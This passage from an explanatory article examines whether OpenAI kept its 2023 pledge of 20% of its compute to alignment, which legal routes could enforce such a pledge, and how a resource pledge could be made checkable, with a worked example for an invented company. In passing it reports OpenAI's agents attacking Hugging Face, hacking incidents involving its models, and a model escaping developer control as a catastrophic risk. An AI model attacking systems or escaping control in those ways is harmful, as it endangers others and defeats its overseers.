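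The recruits could also sue for fraud. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), the California Supreme Court let a man sue an employer that had persuaded him to leave a job in New York for one in Los Angeles, allegedly with promises it never meant to keep. A fraud claim doesn't require a binding contract. But the employee must show that the employer didn't intend to keep the promise when it made it, and the same court had held in *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985) that breaking the promise is not enough to prove this. California generally allows three years from the discovery of a fraud, so a recruit who first learned the facts from Kahn's article in May 2024 would have until about May 2027. No recruit appears to have brought any of these claims.

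### Was the promise sincere?

The fraud claim depends on whether OpenAI ever meant to hand over the compute, which people have argued about since the team broke up. Kahn wrote that his findings raised doubts about how serious the company had ever been.

The best evidence against OpenAI is that nobody seems to have worked out what the promise meant. A company that intends to give up a fifth of its compute would normally start by calculating how much that is and deciding when to provide it. There is no sign that OpenAI did either, and according to Kahn, the team was already getting far less than 20% in the four months before the board crisis.

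Alternatively, OpenAI may have meant to keep the pledge and then run short of compute. This would explain why most of Kahn's sources thought access to compute got worse after November 2023, and the pause in ChatGPT sign-ups that month shows that OpenAI did not invent the shortage to put off the alignment team. Its decision to assign its chief scientist to the project also suggests that the pledge was sincere.

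A weakness of this explanation is that the pledge was fixed in size, so growth in OpenAI's supply should have made it easier to keep. It could still have become harder to keep if demand grew faster than supply. If supply triples while teams ask for five times as much compute, the pledged compute becomes a smaller share of the total, but each GPU is harder to spare. A sincere company in this position might have delivered half of what it pledged and told the team when to expect the rest. The team reportedly got far less than half, with no schedule for the rest.

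Sutskever and Leike may have meant the pledge sincerely while the executives who ran the budget thought of the 20% as an aspiration. Neither explanation allows for this possibility, which fits the evidence best. Leike staked his reputation on the pledge, and there is no sign that he doubted it in 2023. There is also no sign that anyone turned it into a plan that would bind the people who allocated GPUs. If nobody did, OpenAI had no plan that changed circumstances could have disrupted.

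A few internal documents could show whether this is right, and the most useful would be a compute forecast from before 5 July 2023. If it showed alignment's share growing towards a fifth of the secured supply, OpenAI meant what it announced. The first quarterly budget after the announcement would be nearly as useful, since executives probably set it before the board crisis. A small allocation in that budget would suggest that circumstances changed if it was due to rise and cuts came later, or that the people in charge of the budget never took the promise seriously if no increase was planned.

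Records of other teams' requests would help too, by showing whether executives had singled out the Superalignment team.

Litigation can make such records public. During the trial in Musk's lawsuit, Brockman had to read to the jury from his private diary, which Musk's side used as evidence of what the founders intended for the nonprofit. Nobody has yet obtained similar documents about the 20% pledge.

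### Customers, investors and charity law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under a 1983 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, which would help a case about the pledge. But OpenAI made this claim in a research announcement, and somebody deciding whether to pay for ChatGPT in 2023 was probably thinking about how well it worked. Only the FTC, not customers, can sue under section 5, and it has not publicly brought a case over the pledge.

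Investors can sue for securities fraud under federal Rule 10b-5, but they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement of material fact, and that they lost money by relying on it when they bought or sold shares. A promise can count as a false statement if the company did not intend to keep it. The loss would be hardest to prove. OpenAI could use GPUs withheld from alignment for products that earn money, so breaking the pledge may have made the shares more valuable. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a valuation of $852 billion for OpenAI that May. Microsoft, the investor with the most influence, had little reason to want GPUs moved from products to alignment research.

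OpenAI was preparing at the time for a public share offering, which would make false statements riskier. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who buy shares can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving that the company intended to deceive them. If OpenAI wanted to repeat in that document that it was upholding the pledge, its lawyers would have a strong reason to check the figures first.

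Some employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2024), their complaint was about agreements that could stop staff from reporting violations, not about compute.

Charity law looks more promising, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and a nonprofit still oversees the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates, can sue if directors breach their duties or use charitable assets for the wrong purpose. They could try to enforce a donor's condition if someone had given OpenAI money specifically for alignment, but OpenAI got its compute mainly through commercial deals. Its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity is also so broad that directors could defend almost any use of that compute. An attorney general would need something more specific,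 such as proof that the directors knew the public was being misled and did nothing.

These two attorneys general had unusual leverage in 2025, when OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring. They obtained commitments about how the company would govern safety decisions, but no commitment to devote a share of its compute to alignment.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI invoked charity law, but it was not about the compute pledge. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jury took less than two hours to decide that he had filed his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment too late, so it never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk sought to unwind the for-profit company and obtain $150 billion for a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026). Winning would have transformed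 OpenAI without necessarily giving alignment researchers any GPUs.

### Congress and the state attorneys general

Congressional committees can subpoena documents, but the five U.S. senators who asked Altman about the 20% in July 2024 were writing on their own behalf. Lying to Congress in a committee's investigation is a federal crime, but that law probably does not cover Kwon's reply to the five senators, so the reply is weaker evidence than an answer to a committee investigation would be. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed the senators' letter but pointed out that without federal AI legislation the public was relying on voluntary commitments.

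Letters were not much more effective two years later. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for the logs of several hacking incidents involving its models. OpenAI replied, but Casar called the reply "insufficient" because it did not include the logs (Office of Representative Casar, 2026).

Florida has come closest to suing over the pledge. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state recounts the 20% pledge and alleges that OpenAI gave superintelligence alignment only 1% to 2% of its computing power, on its older and weaker chips.

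Florida's complaint does not independently confirm the New Yorker's figures. The state cites the magazine's article elsewhere in the complaint and says that its allegations, apart from the defendants' public statements, rest on "information and belief". OpenAI disputes the allegations, according to Top Class Actions (2026).

The pledge is also a small part of Florida's case, which mainly alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it was neither. Uthmeier wants a court to stop what he calls deceptive practices and a public nuisance and to hold Altman personally liable, but he isn't asking it to make OpenAI give compute to alignment. The lawsuit could still lead to the disclosure of OpenAI's compute budgets, because a judge can order a defendant to hand over relevant documents, and Florida could argue that the budgets are relevant to how OpenAI treated safety.

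California's Unfair Competition Law may suit a broken public pledge better than the other routes. The state's attorney general can sue over a business statement that is likely to deceive the public, without finding a particular victim. Rob Bonta used this law to sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but that suit concerned its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) does not mention the compute pledge. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If he is right, even an official with the power to demand records may have to go to court to get them.

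Private groups can use the same law only if they have lost money or property. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that also sued over the Hugging Face attack, based its right to sue on the staff time and resources it had spent on the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Anyone suing over the 20% pledge would need a comparable loss. One person suing the company listed the pledge among OpenAI's abandoned commitments in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, but no lawsuit to make OpenAI deliver the compute has come to light.

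### Newer state laws on safety statements

When OpenAI made the pledge, no American law dealt specifically with what AI developers said about safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or about how they manage those risks. Catastrophic risks include a model escaping its developer's control and causing mass deaths or enormous damage, which is close to what the Superalignment team was meant to prevent.

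If OpenAI announced today that it had spent a fifth of its 2023 compute on keeping superintelligence under control, and knew this was untrue, the attorney general would have a reasonable case under SB 53. The original pledge and Kwon's letter were made before the law took effect. The OpenAI web page that ConductAtlas recorded in May 2026 is a harder case. It still described a Superalignment team with 20% of the company's compute, which was inaccurate, and the law was in force. But OpenAI could argue that the old page misled nobody because the team's closure had been in the news, and SB 53 exempts statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

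The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, roughly what OpenAI's 2026 compute budget allows it to spend every ten minutes.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, was rewritten and now largely follows the California law, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law requires a developer to devote any compute to safety. A developer that says nothing about its safety budget, or describes it as vaguely as Kwon did, is unlikely to be penalized for that under either law.

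SB 53 does give companies a way to bind themselves. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If OpenAI committed a share of its compute to alignment in its framework, the attorney general could penalise it for falling short. OpenAI could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and explain it within 30 days.

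## What would make a pledge of internal resources checkable

A regulator would have struggled to enforce OpenAI's July 2023 wording even in a legally binding safety framework, because nobody could have worked out what the company had to provide. A checkable pledge needs seven things that this one lacked: a published baseline, a yearly schedule, a named owner, a rule for what counts, a ledger, an outsider who can read the ledger, and a stated consequence for falling short.

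The baseline has to be a number with a unit. OpenAI could have published the chip-hours it had running and on order on 5 July 2023. If it considered that figure too sensitive to publish, it could have given it to an auditor the same day, so that nobody could choose a more convenient baseline later.

The schedule should give an amount for each year. The early amounts can be low, as the Superalignment team's research plan would have justified, as long as the company states them at the outset and the researchers can plan around them.

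The person responsible for the pledge should be whoever allocates the company's GPUs. Leike and Sutskever announced OpenAI's pledge but did not control its GPU budget. An executive who has to sign a quarterly public statement of how much compute the team has received has a reason to check that total before refusing the team's next request.

The company should write down what counts toward the pledge before it starts counting, with examples of what does and doesn't qualify. Otherwise it can meet a fixed target simply by growing and using a broad definition.

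The ledger would take less work than it sounds, because companies with large GPU clusters already use scheduling software that assigns jobs to machines and logs the hours. They would also need to label each job with its project and purpose, and record the requests they refused. Without the refusals, the ledger wouldn't show whether a team received little compute because it asked for little or because the company turned down its requests.

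An outside reader could compare the logged total with the bills from cloud suppliers, then ask the people who ran a random sample of jobs what each job was for. This is a small task compared with recent outside investigations. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another organisation spent six days on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

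The only consequence for a company that admits missing its own target is embarrassment. It could instead sign a contract to pay a named outside research group the value of any missing compute. That group would then have grounds to sue, which nobody clearly had in OpenAI's case.

### A sample quarterly statement

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, promises that over four years alignment research will get an average of 20% of the compute the company had on the day of the announcement. The schedule is 5% in the first year, 15% in the second, 25% in the third and 35% in the fourth. Larkfield measures compute in H100-hours, the work an H100 chip does in an hour. It counts an hour on an older A100 as a third of an H100-hour and an hour on a newer GB200 as two and a half. Its baseline is 200 million H100-hours a quarter, so it owes 30 million in each quarter of the second year.

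Its statement for one of those quarters begins with the chips. All hours are in millions.

| Chip | Chip-hours used by the whole company | Chip-hours used by alignment research | Alignment's share of the chip-hours | Alignment's use in H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 60 | 12 | 20% | 4 |
| H100 | 280 | 10 | 3.6% | 10 |
| GB200 | 120 | 4 | 3.3% | 10 |
| Total | 460 | 26 | 5.7% | 24 |

It then compares that use with the pledge and with the company's supply, which has tripled to 600 million H100-hours a quarter.

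| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Due to alignment research this quarter | 30 million H100-hours |
| Used by alignment research | 24 million |
| Shortfall | 6 million |
| Share of the baseline | 12%, against 15% due |
| Share of current compute | 4% |
| Other safety work, which does not count | 90 million |
| Extra compute requested by alignment researchers | 14 million, of which Larkfield refused 9 million (64%) |
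| Extra compute requested by other research teams | 200 million, of which Larkfield refused 90 million (45%) |

Depending on the baseline, a spokesperson could accurately say that alignment got 12% of compute and a critic that it got 4%. If the statement includes both figures, readers don't have to guess which baseline a percentage refers to, as they still do with the New Yorker's 1% to 2%.

Counting chip-hours can also overstate a team's share of computing power. Alignment researchers got 5.7% of the chip-hours but only 4% of the computing power, because Larkfield gave them a fifth of its A100 time and very little time on newer chips.

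The refusals help explain the shortfall. Larkfield refused 9 million hours and fell short by 6 million, so it would have met its target by granting two-thirds of what it refused. The researchers had enough work to meet the target, and a general shortage can't be the whole explanation, since Larkfield refused a larger share of the alignment researchers' requests than of everyone else's. Nobody has published this comparison for OpenAI.

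At an assumed rental price of $2 per H100-hour, Larkfield would owe the outside group $12 million. It uses $1.2 billion of compute a quarter at that price, so it might be willing to pay and keep the GPUs. The pledge should therefore also add the missing hours to the next quarter's target.

### Promises made since

No AI company is known to publish anything like this, but since 2023 companies have made other promises that outsiders can check against the outcome. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Part of their job would be to verify that the company kept its safety commitments, and a compute pledge needs a similar outside check. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same as Anthropic.

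Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI offered them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unreleased models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project with access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees.

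OpenAI answered that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company fired him, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise". The agreements are for a first phase, so OpenAI could still keep the promise later. But none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as Mowshowitz pointed out, so no assessor has the job of looking into the 20% pledge.

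Because the assessors published their terms, outsiders could see within a day or so that OpenAI had delivered less than Altman promised, whereas they have argued about the compute pledge for more than two years. Some of those terms would also suit a compute ledger. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, but not of a finding just because it is unfavourable, and lets Apollo explain how removals affected its conclusions. This is better than the arrangement in June, when METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

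In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, "each expect to invest at least $1 billion" over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. This pledge is easier to check than 20% of an undisclosed quantity because it gives a sum in dollars and an end date. But it gives no yearly amounts, "capacity in this area" could cover a great deal, and a company can expect to invest money and then not do it. CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* made the wording firmer by describing the companies as "committing" the money, much as OpenAI's pledge became larger in the retelling. Accenture is also an awkward choice of outside reader because it already had a business partnership with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter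 in which a group of evaluators argued against assessors having other significant business with the companies they assess.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models whenever their capabilities outran its ability to follow the policy's safety procedures. It dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic at least made the change openly, in a policy with numbered versions, so anyone can compare the old text with the new. But an open amendment doesn't help people who relied on the old promise. A pledge meant to last four years should say that the company can't weaken it during that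 time, or can do so only after long notice.

Anthropic's slowdown later that year shows why the baseline needs to be on record beforehand. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company said in November that it had moved the start of its next model's initial training from November to January. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date, so outsiders can't confirm the delay. The post still accepts that some delay occurred, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A company that wanted people to believe its compute statement could put it in the same kind of document.

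The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the most signatories of these promises. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI presenting its November agreements as partly fulfilling the accord. That may be right, since the accord asks for less than Altman had promised two weeks before. But an auditor of a company's controls will check a share of compute only if the company has set one and included it in the audit.

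### Proposals for a fixed share, and the record on voluntary promises

Some researchers want every developer to reserve a share of its resources for safety. The best-known proposal is in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published in 2023, three months after OpenAI's pledge, and revised for *Science* in 2024. The paper called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. In autumn 2023, an international group of scientists that included Bengio asked developers for the same minimum in a statement from a meeting at Ditchley Park in England.

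A third of the research budget would grow with the company, whereas OpenAI's 20% was a fixed amount. Suppose research uses half of a company's compute and its budget is spent entirely on compute. A third of that budget would then be a sixth of the company's compute. With the supply assumed earlier, safety research would get about 17 of 100 units in the first year and 450 of 2,700 in the fourth. A fixed 20 units would be slightly more in the first year but less than a twentieth as much in the fourth. The proposal also covers a broader subject than superintelligence alignment, and Bengio and colleagues didn't include an accounting rule. Governments could require the same share of every company, which would address the worry that a careful developer loses ground to its rivals, but no government is known to have done so.

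It is hard to say how far companies are from a third, because no study appears to have measured how much of its compute any leading developer uses for safety. The available staffing figures are poor too. Tom's Guide repeats a documentary's claim that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 specifically on safety. The safety figure looks too low, since by Leike's account more than a hundred people at OpenAI alone were involved in practical alignment in 2023.

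Researchers have done better at measuring whether companies keep voluntary commitments in general. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration. The administration began obtaining these commitments in the same month that OpenAI made its pledge. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, the average was 17%. The scores depend on what companies disclose, so a company that kept a commitment without disclosing it would score badly.

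Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* has a similar limit. Its assessors award OpenAI points for individual disclosures, such as the name of the program that collects web pages for training and how website owners can opt out of it. They could score a quarterly compute statement the same way, but the score would show only whether OpenAI published one, not whether it was true. Even legally backed promises are hard to check from outside. When the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance with its agreements with the two attorneys general, it had to rely on public information.

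A study of the chemical industry suggests why reporting requirements and penalties matter for voluntary pledges. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) examined Responsible Care, a safety and environmental code that the American chemical industry adopted after the Bhopal disaster. They found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members, and argued that such codes are hard to sustain without explicit penalties. The comparison was possible only because American law required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not they had joined. AI companies don't have to report how they divide their compute.

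### Objections

Any fixed share gives a company a reason to relabel its work. Larkfield used 90 million H100-hours for safety work that didn't count towards its pledge. If it reclassified 6 million of them as alignment research, it would eliminate the shortfall without doing any more research. An outside reader who samples jobs should catch the crude cases, and a sudden rise in one category matched by a fall in another would reveal some of the others, but borderline cases will remain. Tech Trenches notes the same weakness in Anthropic's new rule that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. No definition will fix this completely, but a company can make relabelling less useful by publishing each category separately, so that readers can decide for themselves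 which ones count.

Compute might not be what holds safety research back. The Superalignment team's best-known experiments needed little of it, and more GPUs would not have given the team better ideas. Forcing a company to use up a quota could be harmful if researchers ran pointless experiments to meet it. This is a good reason to measure what the company makes available as well as what researchers use, and to let researchers turn down compute they don't need. If Larkfield had granted every request and still had GPUs left over, its statement would be evidence that compute wasn't the constraint, and the company could reasonably spend the money on salaries or outside grants instead. The objection is weaker than it was in 2023, because AI agents, which run on compute, can now do part of the research.

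Companies will object most strongly to disclosure, because compute figures are useful to rivals. Larkfield could give the full tables to its auditor and publish only percentages, but if it reported a share of 12% of the baseline and 4% of current compute, rivals could work out that its supply had tripled. Such percentages would reveal little new about OpenAI, since Friar has already published the company's capacity year by year.

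Companies also disclose secrets when they see a reason to. OpenAI recently released figures for how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had improved over time, "despite its competitive sensitivity", because it wanted an industry standard based on that measure. But the worry is real. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz gives protecting intellectual property as one reason neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has provided full employee-like access.

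At least one outside organisation, METR, has already seen figures of this kind. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic showed them how much compute it used for training in each area. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report, Anthropic then removed much of the most informative evidence from the published version. METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, because much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. Deciding whether a company delivered 24 million or 30 million hours takes much less judgement, so readers would lose less by relying on an auditor.
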